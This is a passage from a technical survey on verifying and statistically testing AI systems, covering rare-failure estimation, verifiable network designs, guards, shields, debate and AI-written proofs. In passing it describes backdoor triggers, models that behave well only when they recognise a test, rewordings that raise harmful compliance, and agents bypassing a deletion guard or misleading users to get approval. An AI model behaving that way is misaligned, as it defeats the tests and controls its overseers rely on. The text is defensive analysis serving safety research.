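With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is 1.16. In practice, the developer has to estimate $p_A$. If all 100,000 noisy copies give answer A, then $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. A radius of $5\sigma$ at the same confidence would take 24 million copies, all giving answer A.

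The proof applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs for each answer and usually loses some accuracy because of the noise. It also covers only one input at a time.

### Making rare failures common

Plain sampling is impractical for very rare failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that measuring a probability of $10^{-9}$ with a relative standard error of 10% requires about $10^{11}$ runs.

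Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing from another distribution $q$, under which failures are more common, and correcting for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of $x$, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}(x\text{ fails})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[x\text{ fails}]\right].$$

The rough brake network fails on about 1/750,000 of the square of possible scores. Suppose a gradient attack has found a failure near (10, 10), and the tester draws both scores from between 6 and 11. This smaller square has 1/400 of the original area, so each failure counts as 1/400. About one draw in 1,900 fails, so the tester needs only 1/400 as many draws for the same accuracy. But if there were a second group of failures outside the smaller square, the estimate would be too low, and the tester could not tell from the sample.

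The same idea works for the random choices a language model makes when answering a fixed prompt. Here $x$ is the model's answer, and $q$ is a version of the model that fails more often. Safety training often leaves a small probability of failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token. When it generated 10,000 random answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

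To build $q$, Angell and colleagues make the model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. They also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens or blend the two models' probabilities. Both adjustments keep the weights $p(x)/q(x)$ from varying too much, so a few answers with enormous weights don't dominate the average.

Yang and colleagues instead train the model's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested over 300 events, mostly the appearance of particular words, because they could compute reliable reference values for these. The model assigns a probability to every next token, so even an answer without the word contributes to the reference value. In GPT-2, estimates from 128 samples were still rough for events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$, and on average one in twenty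 was off by a factor of 16 or more.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged and redistribute the sampling effort while it writes. They start many answers in parallel and pause at regular points to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to lead to a failure. Each group gets about the same number of continuations, so the method copies answers in small groups and drops some in large ones. It then adjusts the answers' weights to keep each group's total weight the same. The estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping can make the method less efficient than plain sampling.

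| Method | Rarest events with a reference value | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues: altered activations | about $10^{-4}$ | 10–20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues: altered weights | about $10^{-9}$ | over 800 times less computing below $10^{-7}$, training included |
| Liu and colleagues: redistributed effort | about $10^{-5}$ | about 2 times fewer samples for one story prompt |

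Average results can make these methods look more precise than they are. For that story prompt, the average of 40 estimates from the best setting of Liu and colleagues' method was within 1% of the reference value, but a single estimate had a standard deviation 1.7 times the probability itself.

The method has an advantage if the definition of failure changes later, because it can reuse the old samples. When the definition of a toxic story was broadened, the method's better settings gave estimates within about 3% of the new reference values. Two methods whose sampling targeted the original definition gave estimates up to 61% too low.

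All these methods need some signal that an unfinished or harmless answer is close to a failure. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a score to guide local changes to existing answers. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, this method found no examples of events with probability below about $10^{-5}$.

### Rare inputs

Failures can also be rare because few inputs cause them. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied how often a random input makes a model output a particular token, when the model always chooses the most likely one. The experiments used transformers with one to four layers and tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimation method could run the model 65,536 times, while the reference probabilities came from 4.3 billion samples.

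Importance sampling gave the best results, but it has to find at least one failing input. The alternative is to extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. Wu and Hilton split each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produce the rare token even if no sampled input did.

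The trick assumes that the two parts are independent, but they can be uncorrelated without being independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested the methods on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often estimated the probabilities of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate them. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust each method's outputs before scoring them, which a developer with a real model couldn't do.

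Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the rare event into a series of steps. It starts with activations from a simple distribution fitted to the real ones, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes small random changes to them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each step, so ten steps that each keep 10% would give an estimate of $10^{-10}$. This method had less bias than the recombination method, but its errors varied more from token to token. The better choice depends on which kind of error is more harmful. Someone who wants to avoid underestimating a catastrophic risk may prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

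It may even be possible to estimate failure rates without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer. So far its theorem covers only the average over networks with random weights, as their width goes to infinity, so it doesn't apply to trained models.

### Forecasting larger deployments

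A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before releasing it to users who will send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour, which can be well above zero even if the first few answers are harmless. They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to predict how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts.

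Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts each have a failure probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. In Jones and colleagues' model, it falls by another third each time the fraction of prompts becomes ten times smaller. The forecast is therefore $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

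A test of this forecasting method on Claude 3 and 3.5 models used prompts that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When 900 prompts were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

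At least one failure can be likely across many prompts even if failure is unlikely on each one. With 100,000 prompts that each have a failure probability of $10^{-5}$, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, far less than a billion prompts a day would require. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and didn't study users whose requests change over time or attackers who adapt to the model.

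### When the sample misses what matters

Suppose someone has tampered with the disk assistant so that it deletes every file when a request contains a particular 64-bit string. A uniformly random string matches with probability 1 in $1.8\times10^{19}$, so a tester trying a billion samples per second would need 585 years on average to find it. Three million runs without a failure would correctly show that the failure rate on random strings is below one in a million, but anyone who knows the string could cause a failure every time.

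Importance sampling doesn't help find a trigger string if a string with 63 correct bits has the same effect as one with none, because partial matches then can't guide the search. A complete verifier that reads the weights could find the trigger in principle, but deciding whether a network has such triggers is hard in general.

Attackers without a secret string also choose their prompts rather than drawing them at random. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to deceive the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A low failure rate for one wording is therefore little evidence of a low rate for another, and establishing a limit on the failure rate for every wording again requires a search.

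The inputs in ordinary use can also differ from those in the test. If no kind of input is more than $k$ times as common in ordinary use as in the test, the failure rate can grow by at most a factor of $k$. With $k=100$, a failure rate of one in a million in the test becomes at most one in ten thousand in ordinary use. But if 1% of inputs in ordinary use are of a kind that the test left out, the network could fail on all of them, and the overall failure rate could be slightly above 1%.

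Errors in judging the runs also affect the result. If the judge misses half of all failures, three million runs with no detected failures support an upper limit of two in a million on the failure rate, rather than one in a million. If it wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, the same test produces about 300 false alarms that someone has to examine.

A model that can recognise tests is a harder problem, because it may behave well only during tests. If so, every sample comes from a situation in which it behaves well, and three billion clean runs would be no more informative about real use than three million. More realistic tests help only to the extent that the model can't tell them from real use.

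Sampling from real use avoids this problem. With a billion runs a day, checking a random 0.3% of one day's runs gives the required three million. If the model can't detect which runs will be checked, it can't behave well only in those. But most of the runs finish before anyone checks them, and at a failure rate of one in a million, about 1,000 of that day's runs have already failed.

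## Restricting the system so that proof is feasible

Sampling can show that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. A developer who needs a proof can instead build a system that is easier to verify. The hardness theorems apply to broad families of networks and programs. Some smaller families are much easier to verify, although the systems in them can usually do less.

### Lattice networks

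Changing how a network's layers combine can make it easy to verify, but making it narrower does not. A two-level lattice network computes $N$ linear functions of its inputs, takes the minimum within each of $M$ groups of these functions, and outputs the largest of the minimums. The exact brake for the disk assistant can be written as a two-level lattice network whose linear functions are the two scores, each in its own group, so the output is the larger score.

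*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) proved that for any fixed number of inputs, verifying a lattice network takes time polynomial in $N$ and $M$. The network's choice among its $N$ linear functions depends only on how their values rank, and the ranking can change only where two of them are equal. At most $N(N-1)/2$ flat boundaries of this kind divide the input space into regions. Within each region, the network is a single linear function, so linear programs can check the specification there.

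100 linear functions have up to 4,950 boundaries. These create at most about 12 million regions for two inputs, but the limit for ten inputs is $2.4\times10^{30}$. Networks with one hidden layer behave similarly, and the computation required grows polynomially with the number of units and exponentially with the number of inputs.

Reachability is NP-complete for ordinary deep networks even with a single input, so the lattice form moves the problem into P when the number of inputs is fixed. But a lattice network may have to be much larger. For example, a layer that computes $2\max(0,x)-4\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Twenty such layers in a row have 40 units and produce a zigzag with $2^{20}$ straight pieces. No two pieces lie on the same line, so a lattice network for the same function needs over a million linear functions. A lattice network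 saves space only when the same linear function applies in many separate regions, because it needs to store that function only once.

*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) studies lattice networks that control physical systems whose next state is a fixed linear function of the current state and the controller's output. If the number of state variables is fixed, a verifier can take time polynomial in the controller's size to compute the exact set of states reachable in one step. This set can consist of many separate pieces, and each piece can split again at the next step, so an exact calculation over many steps may still take too long. Ferlez and Shoukry's tool therefore encloses the reachable states in a box after each step. It was up to 5,000 times faster than an existing tool, and its boxes had between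 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of the other tool's.

### Monotone networks and limited slopes

A network is monotone if raising an input never lowers its output. Checking this for an arbitrary network is coNP-complete, but a designer can guarantee it by allowing no negative weights. If the allowed inputs form a box, a monotone network's output is lowest where every input is at its minimum. So if a monotone brake outputs at least 10 at (10, 0) and at (0, 10), those two forward passes prove that it does so whenever either score is at least 10. The rough brake passes at both points but fails at (10, 10), because it isn't monotone.

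Banning negative weights rules out many useful functions. Every ReLU network without negative weights satisfies

$$f(100,100)+f(0,0)\;\ge\;f(100,0)+f(0,100).$$

The larger of two scores violates this inequality by 100, because the left side is 100 and the right side is 200. Any such network meant to return the larger score must therefore be wrong by at least 25 at one of these four points. A designer could safely use the sum of the scores instead, but the assistant would then ask about a file with scores of 6 and 6. Lattice networks avoid this problem, since a maximum of minimums is monotone whenever the linear functions are. Joseph Sill showed in 1997 that these networks can approximate any reasonably smooth monotone function.

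Monotonicity helps much less if the allowed inputs don't form a box. Suppose a specification requires certain pairs of inputs to add up to 1. The first input of each pair can then represent "$a$" and the second "not $a$". A monotone network can take the maximum over the literals in each clause of a 3-SAT formula and the minimum over all clauses. Its output can reach 1 exactly when the formula has a solution, so reachability is NP-complete again.

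Designers can also limit how steeply the output changes. A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the output by at most $Lr$. If $L=1$ and the output is 12, no change to the input smaller than 2 can bring the output below 10. One forward pass is enough to prove this, whereas deciding robustness around a point is coNP-complete in general. The test is sound but not complete, because the output may change more slowly than the limit allows.

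A network has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input. Computing the smallest valid $L$ for an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so designers usually limit the constant of each layer and multiply these limits to get a valid $L$ for the whole network. The limits restrict what the network can learn. With $L=1$, for example, it can't output 0 for one input and 10 for another that is less than 10 away.

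A program can verify a whole region this way by testing a grid of points. If the brake has $L=1$, measured by the larger of the two score changes, and its output is at least 10 at every point on a grid with spacing 0.2, then its output is at least 9.9 everywhere between those points. This takes about 250,000 forward passes for two scores and about $10^{27}$ for ten.

### Training for provable bounds

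A less restrictive option is to keep an ordinary architecture and train the network so that bounds that are quick to compute are tight enough to prove the property. For each training example, a program bounds the network's outputs over all allowed changes to the input and penalises the network if the bounds permit a wrong answer.

Making a network easier to verify can change the function it computes, as the two-unit network for $|x|$ shows. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 1, but interval bounds only prove that it is at most 2. Halving the output weights lowers the proven bound to 1, but the network then computes $|x|/2$.

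Training a network to be easy to verify doesn't put verification in a lower complexity class, because the training may not succeed. If the developer accepts only networks that pass a polynomial-time bound check, verification is guaranteed to be fast, but many safe networks will fail the check. Accuracy usually falls too. Kaulen's two provably robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were right on roughly 85% of unchanged images, while ordinary classifiers exceed 95%.

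### Limiting time and detail

Limiting the number of steps lowers the complexity class for most systems that act over time, provided that the limit is written in unary:

| Question | No limit on steps | Limited steps |
|---|---|---|
| Does a program with a short description ever break a "never" rule? | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| Does a ReLU network in a loop, with exact arithmetic, ever reach a bad state? | Undecidable | NP-complete |
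| Does some policy reach the goal often enough, with states described by variables? | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A proof for 1,000 steps does not exclude a later violation, so a developer can stop the assistant after 1,000 steps and erase its memory. If the proof covers every possible state of the disk at the start, it then covers any number of sessions. But the assistant cannot do tasks that take more than 1,000 steps, and it forgets earlier approvals. If it is allowed to leave notes for itself on the disk, the proof has to hold for any notes it could find there.

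Another way to simplify the problem is to replace the system with a finite abstraction, which groups similar states into cells. One cell leads to another if at least one state in the first can move to a state in the second. Every run of the original system then has a matching run in the abstraction, so a safety proof for the abstraction also holds for the original. For a fixed specification, checking the abstraction takes time linear in the number of cells and steps between them, even if the original problem is undecidable.

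The abstraction may also contain runs that the real system can't produce. For the cart whose controller brakes it to a standstill, suppose the position cells are 10 centimetres wide and speeds are grouped in steps of 0.1 metres per second. A stationary cart then shares a cell with carts moving at up to 0.1 metres per second, some of which will enter the next position cell. The abstraction doesn't record that the cart has stopped, so it allows the cart to creep from cell to cell until it hits the end of the track. A separate cell for a speed of exactly 0 removes this false alarm.

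Finer cells give fewer false alarms, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, a system with two variables has 10,000 cells and one with ten variables has $10^{20}$.

### Verifying the code around the model

A language model can delete a file only by outputting a request, which ordinary software then carries out or refuses. Many safety rules can therefore be proved by verifying this software alone, without assuming anything about what the model outputs.

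Suppose a program called a guard handles all deletion requests and keeps a separate record for each file. The record is *idle* if there is no permission, *asked* if the user hasn't yet replied to a question, and *approved* if the user has agreed to one deletion. A fourth state, *violated*, means that the assistant deleted the file without approval. The table shows the next state after each event:

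| State | Model asks the user | Model requests deletion | User says yes | User says no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | asked | idle (blocked) | idle | idle |
| asked | asked | asked (blocked) | approved | idle |
| approved | approved | idle (file deleted) | approved | idle |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

All other events leave the state unchanged. The record starts in *idle*, and none of the 12 entries in the first three rows leads to *violated*, so the assistant never deletes a file without approval. Without the guard, the two blocked entries would lead to *violated*, and a single deletion request would be a counterexample.

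The proof makes no assumptions about the model, so it holds even if the model has a trillion weights or a hidden backdoor, and it remains valid if the developer replaces the model. Verifying the whole assistant is PSPACE-complete with fixed disk space and undecidable with unlimited space, but checking the guard takes time proportional to the size of its table. For 1,000 files, the guard's records have $3^{1000}$ possible combinations. Checking the same 12 table entries covers them all, because the records don't affect one another and the rule concerns one file at a time.

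The proof assumes that every deletion goes through the guard. If the model can run arbitrary commands, it can bypass the guard by overwriting a file with blanks. The proof also assumes that the "yes" comes from the user, not from text the model wrote. Even then, the model could describe someone's thesis as a temporary file and obtain a valid approval to delete it.

Assuming the model can output anything also makes some useful properties false. For example, "every request eventually gets an answer" fails because the model might never answer. The surrounding code can restore this property by sending a standard reply after a time limit, but no proof about the code can guarantee that the model's own answer will be helpful.

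The table also assumes that events happen one at a time. If the guard handles two deletion requests in parallel, both may read *approved* before either resets the record, and one approval then permits two deletions. Such race conditions are common in real software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 translate the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, into formal languages. This led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very good way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't yet show that the code is correct.

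### Shields

A guard that blocks only the forbidden action may react too late. The assistant can't stop the clean-up script once it starts, so the guard has to block the script rather than the later deletion. A *shield*, a term Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced in 2015, blocks every action that could lead to a state from which failure can't be avoided.

A program can build a shield by marking the forbidden states and then working backwards, as in the safety test for learned policies, to mark every state where each action could lead to a marked state. The shield then permits any action whose possible outcomes are all unmarked. Every unmarked state has at least one such action, so the agent always has a permitted action.

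Computing a shield takes time linear in the number of transitions if the states are listed. If a program describes the states instead, deciding whether the starting state is safe is EXPTIME-complete, because the agent needs a safe action for every possible response of the environment. Verifying a given agent in the same environment is only PSPACE-complete. Building a shield for a large environment can therefore be harder than verifying one agent, although the shield works for every agent. In practice, developers describe the environment with few states, which makes the shield block some harmless actions.

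A system can also require proofs before a run starts, rather than block actions during it. One such system, described in the newsletter *may june 2025 progress in guaranteed safe ai*, generates a precondition for each dangerous function call in a program that a language model writes. The model must prove each precondition in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. In a case study on file access, the resulting code provably avoided a common weakness in which a crafted path leads out of the permitted folder. Generating the code took one attempt and 3,350 tokens.

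Results for complete agents are less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for agents. In one study with household agents, runtime monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65%. In another, with agents that carried out customer transactions, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often found other unsafe routes.

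These systems don't provide a guarantee like the guard's, which covers every deletion request. The second result shows that an incomplete set of rules may let some harm through and also prevent useful work. Translating rules into formal languages was another weak point. On one benchmark, only 25–34% of language models' translations into a planning language had the intended meaning. Dantas and colleagues gave most of the review's main findings their lowest certainty rating, because each rests on only one or two studies.

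### Certificates of safety

The developer of a system can also be required to supply a proof, so that the user only has to check it. Although a counterexample is short, a proof of safety may be exponentially long. For example, branch and bound produces a list of $6^{20}$ cases for the network that adds up 20 triangles.

For systems that act over time, a more compact certificate is an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that includes the starting state, excludes every bad state, and has no step leading out of it. For the guard, the set {idle, asked, approved} is an inductive invariant. A checker only has to consider one step from each state in the set, yet the result holds for runs of any length.

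If a circuit describes the invariant of a program with 60 bits of memory, checking the invariant is in coNP, because a single state or step is enough to show any error. If no invariant is given, verifying the program is PSPACE-complete. Ferlez and Shoukry used the same idea in 2020 to check that a lattice controller never lets a linear system leave a given set of states.

The difficulty is finding the invariant. The set of reachable states is always an invariant for a safe program, but there may be no small circuit that describes it. If every safe program had an invariant described by a small circuit, one could decide safety by guessing the circuit and checking it for all states. That would place every PSPACE problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

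### Debates and interactive proofs

Allowing the checker to ask questions makes proofs much more powerful. Suppose an accuser claims that an assistant with 60 bits of memory can get from its starting state to a bad state, and a defender denies it. The accuser names a state halfway along the supposed run, the defender chooses which half to dispute, and they repeat this on the disputed half. After 60 rounds, only one step is left, and a judge can check it by running the program once.

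If the bad state is reachable, the accuser can always name a state on a real run that makes both halves correct. If it is not reachable, at least one half is false whatever state the accuser names, and the defender can dispute that half. The judge reads about 3,600 bits, although the run could have $2^{60}$ steps. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debates with a human judge. They showed that with optimal debaters, a polynomial-time judge can decide every problem in PSPACE.

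An interactive proof needs only one untrusted prover, because random questions replace the opponent. Suppose an assistant has two settings, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and fails exactly when both are 1. The product $ab$ is then 1 for the failing combination and 0 for the other three. A dishonest prover claims that no combination fails.

The verifier first asks for the sum of $ab$ over both values of $b$, written as a polynomial in $a$. The correct answer is $a$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 instead of the claimed 0, so sending it would expose the lie. The prover has to send a polynomial whose values add up to 0, such as $1-2a$.

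The verifier then replaces $a$ with a random number $r$ and continues with $b$. All calculations are modulo a large prime. The false polynomial agrees with the true one at only one value, so the prover almost certainly has to defend another false claim about $r$. Finally, the verifier replaces $b$ with a random number $s$, computes $rs$ itself and finds the mismatch.

With 60 settings, the protocol takes 60 rounds instead of $2^{60}$ evaluations. If the prime is $2^{61}-1$ and the formula has degree at most 100 in each setting, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below one in $10^{14}$. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and Adi Shamir then extended it to all of PSPACE. The verifier needs an exact formula for the property and random numbers that the prover can't predict. Although the proof is easy to check, the prover may need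 exponential time to find it.

Debates don't need an exact formula, so they could cover questions that only a human can judge. But the defender has to recognise which half of a run is false, and that can be as hard as the original problem. A dishonest accuser could make what researchers call an obfuscated argument, by naming a halfway state for which nobody can tell in a reasonable time which half is false.

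Prover-estimator debate tries to avoid requiring a debater to find the flaw in an argument. A prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, an estimator gives each a probability, and the prover chooses which estimate to challenge. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains the assumptions behind the protocol's guarantee. The conclusion must not depend on any single uncertain step, and the estimator needs more computing power than the prover by a certain factor. The proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm.

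The guarantee also holds only in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and training may not reach one. Systematic errors by human judges are another open problem. When a debate cannot establish any answer to a question, current theorems allow it to output anything. AISI considers all existing debate protocols insufficient in at least some way, so none can yet replace a proof.

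### AI-written proofs of software

Until recently, most of the effort in verifying ordinary software went into writing the proofs, which took experts years. AI has sharply reduced this work. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that the AI doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof and the AI can try again.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented work with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern the compiled code, so they don't rely on the compiler being correct. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that none of 239 test programs crashes on any input under 64 megabytes, assuming that a formal model of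 the processor and operating system is accurate. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

Two similar results followed within weeks. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reported a proof covering the complete execution of a Linux program on x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, used Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions. Its agents wrote over three million lines of proof. The verified program handles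 one-to-one messaging and does not include all of Signal's library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

A verified program can still have bugs in the parts that the proof doesn't cover. A general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in the language Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data for inputs under one gigabyte (*signal shot pre launch*). *log who watches the watchers* describes a later test in which a Claude agent ran the program 105 million times. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside what the proofs covered (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, 2026). One was in Lean's runtime, the software that every Lean program relies on.

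Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved. Users still have to trust the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. A mistake in any of these can invalidate a claim about all inputs, whereas a bug found by testing is easy to confirm.

These methods should work well for a guard like the one above because it is a small program, its specification fits in one sentence, and its developer can redesign it if a proof fails. A 64-megabyte input can take more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ values, far more than the $10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. The number of inputs does not prevent a proof, because programmers divide the work into functions and loops, and a proof can handle each part once and reuse the result.

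Nobody knows a comparable way to divide the weights of a language model into parts with simple specifications. The zlib theorem states exactly what correct decompression means, but nobody has a similarly exact definition of a harmless answer. Models also lack many desirable properties, because a model that samples each token from its whole vocabulary can produce almost any output.

Better AI provers don't change a problem's complexity class. Deciding whether a statement has a proof within a given length limit, with the limit written in unary, is NP-complete, but AI can still be very good at finding such proofs when they exist. If the shortest proof about a network's weights has $10^{15}$ cases, a better prover can help only by finding a different kind of argument or by helping the developer build a network with a shorter proof.

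## Judging claims that AI can or cannot be verified

Several recent papers use hardness theorems to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is safe, while other researchers expect proofs of safety to become routine. Both sides often start from correct theorems, so the main thing to check is whether the conclusion concerns the same problem as the theorem. Six questions help:

1. Which system is it, and in what form does the verifier receive it? Finding a path to a bad state is in P for a list of states but PSPACE-complete for a program.
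2. Which property? "Never delete an unapproved file" has a formal specification, while "be harmless" does not.
3. Which quantifier? One failing input settles a "some" question, but an "all" question may have no short proof.
4. Which inputs, and how many steps? Whether a transformer accepts any prompt can be undecidable for prompts of unlimited length and NP-complete within a context window.
5. Is the answer exact or approximate? Checking exact optimality over a long horizon can take exponential time even where near-optimality is easy to check.
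6. Does the claim concern every system in a class, or one particular system? A complexity class only describes the former.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites three theorems, which show that checking LTL properties is PSPACE-complete, checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, and checking certain transformers is EXPSPACE-complete. These theorems concern different problems, so they don't combine into one increasingly strong result. The first problem is hard because formulas can be long, and it takes polynomial time when the formula is fixed and the system's states are listed explicitly. The second covers a single pass through a network. The third assumes prompts of any length and unique-hard attention, which deployed models don't use. Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results and that particular systems may be easy to verify. The paper's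 case against guarantees therefore depends mainly on its other arguments, especially those about human values.

### Running the system or reading its weights

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Ayushi Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast if alignment means correct behaviour on every input. The first of two proofs uses the NP-hardness of verifying ReLU networks. If P ≠ NP, this rules out such a verifier for all networks and all linear specifications. But Agarwal wrongly extends the claim to any property that some networks have and others lack. For example, one forward pass is enough to check whether the output is positive when every input is 0.

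The second proof assumes that a fast verifier gets information about a system only by running it on a limited number of inputs. Some aligned system and some misaligned system would then give the same answers on all the inputs tested. However, Agarwal's own definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that reads the weights can draw conclusions about inputs it never tests.

In the paper's main example, a classifier has one parameter $\theta$, outputs 1 for inputs above $\theta$ and 0 for all others, and counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Agarwal argues that no verifier can distinguish $\theta=0.04$ from $\theta=0.06$ without a query between those two values. But a verifier that can read $\theta$ only has to compare it with 0.05. Even a verifier that can't read $\theta$ could query the input 0.05, for which the classifier outputs 1 if $\theta=0.04$ and 0 if $\theta=0.06$.

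Agarwal also trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 throughout a square. Interval bounds were enough to prove this for boxes covering up to 49% of the square, but not for larger ones. The paper presents this result as confirmation of the second theorem. However, 32 lines, one per hidden unit, divide the plane into at most 529 regions, so a complete verifier could settle the question by solving at most 529 small linear programs. The bounds may have been too loose, or the property may be false, since the network was right at only 95% of the points on a test grid.

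*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the same assumption in a theorem about practical verifiers. If a verifier inspects a system's answers to finitely many inputs, another system can behave well on those inputs and badly on the rest. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't affect proofs that analyse a system's rules, such as the one about the deletion guard.

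### Every program or one program

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Agarwal and Gumbau Mezquita both apply this theorem to AI systems that can simulate any program. The theorem also implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. Yet computer scientists have proved many particular sorting programs correct, and Agarwal uses sorting to illustrate what a proof can achieve. Rice's theorem therefore leaves open whether a particular program can be proved to have a given property.

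Agarwal accepts that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision can't simulate every program, so Rice's theorem doesn't cover them. Gumbau Mezquita tries to close this gap with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide which logical statements hold in every finite structure. In the paper, these structures stand for all possible hardware configurations. But a developer deploys one configuration, and Gumbau Mezquita concedes that checking one is decidable, though possibly very slow. Gumbau Mezquita also infers from P ≠ PSPACE that some of these checks need exponential time. That assumption only rules out polynomial time, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, as the new 3-SAT algorithms show.

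Gumbau Mezquita replies that a general AI will modify itself, so a certificate would have to cover whatever it becomes. The paper considers modification rules that turn at least one safe system into an unsafe one. Under some further conditions, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the next modification under such a rule will change the system's safety. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

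This conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer can restrict the changes. For example, the proof about the deletion guard would still hold even if the model rewrote its own weights every night, as long as the model couldn't alter or bypass the guard. According to the paper itself, the theorem may not apply to a system with a small, fixed set of permitted modifications, though such a system would be less able to improve.

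Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI systems can't certify one another, because a supervisor able to understand a general AI would have to be equally general and would then need a supervisor of its own. But a supervisor that only checks proofs, which something else must still find, can be a small, fixed program, even if the proofs are about systems far more complicated than itself.

### No failures or very few

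In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) tries to extend the result that perfect safety is hard to prove to systems that may fail occasionally. Even very low failure rates matter. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions per second, with one failure per billion decisions, will fail about every 11.6 days.

Ruling out every failure is coNP-complete in Yao's setting, and the proof still works if the tolerated failure rate is below the smallest non-zero failure rate the system could have. The paper puts this threshold at roughly $2^{-m}$, up to a constant factor in the exponent, where $m$ measures how many different behaviours the system can have. It then claims that a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ is in the hard region for any sufficiently complex system.

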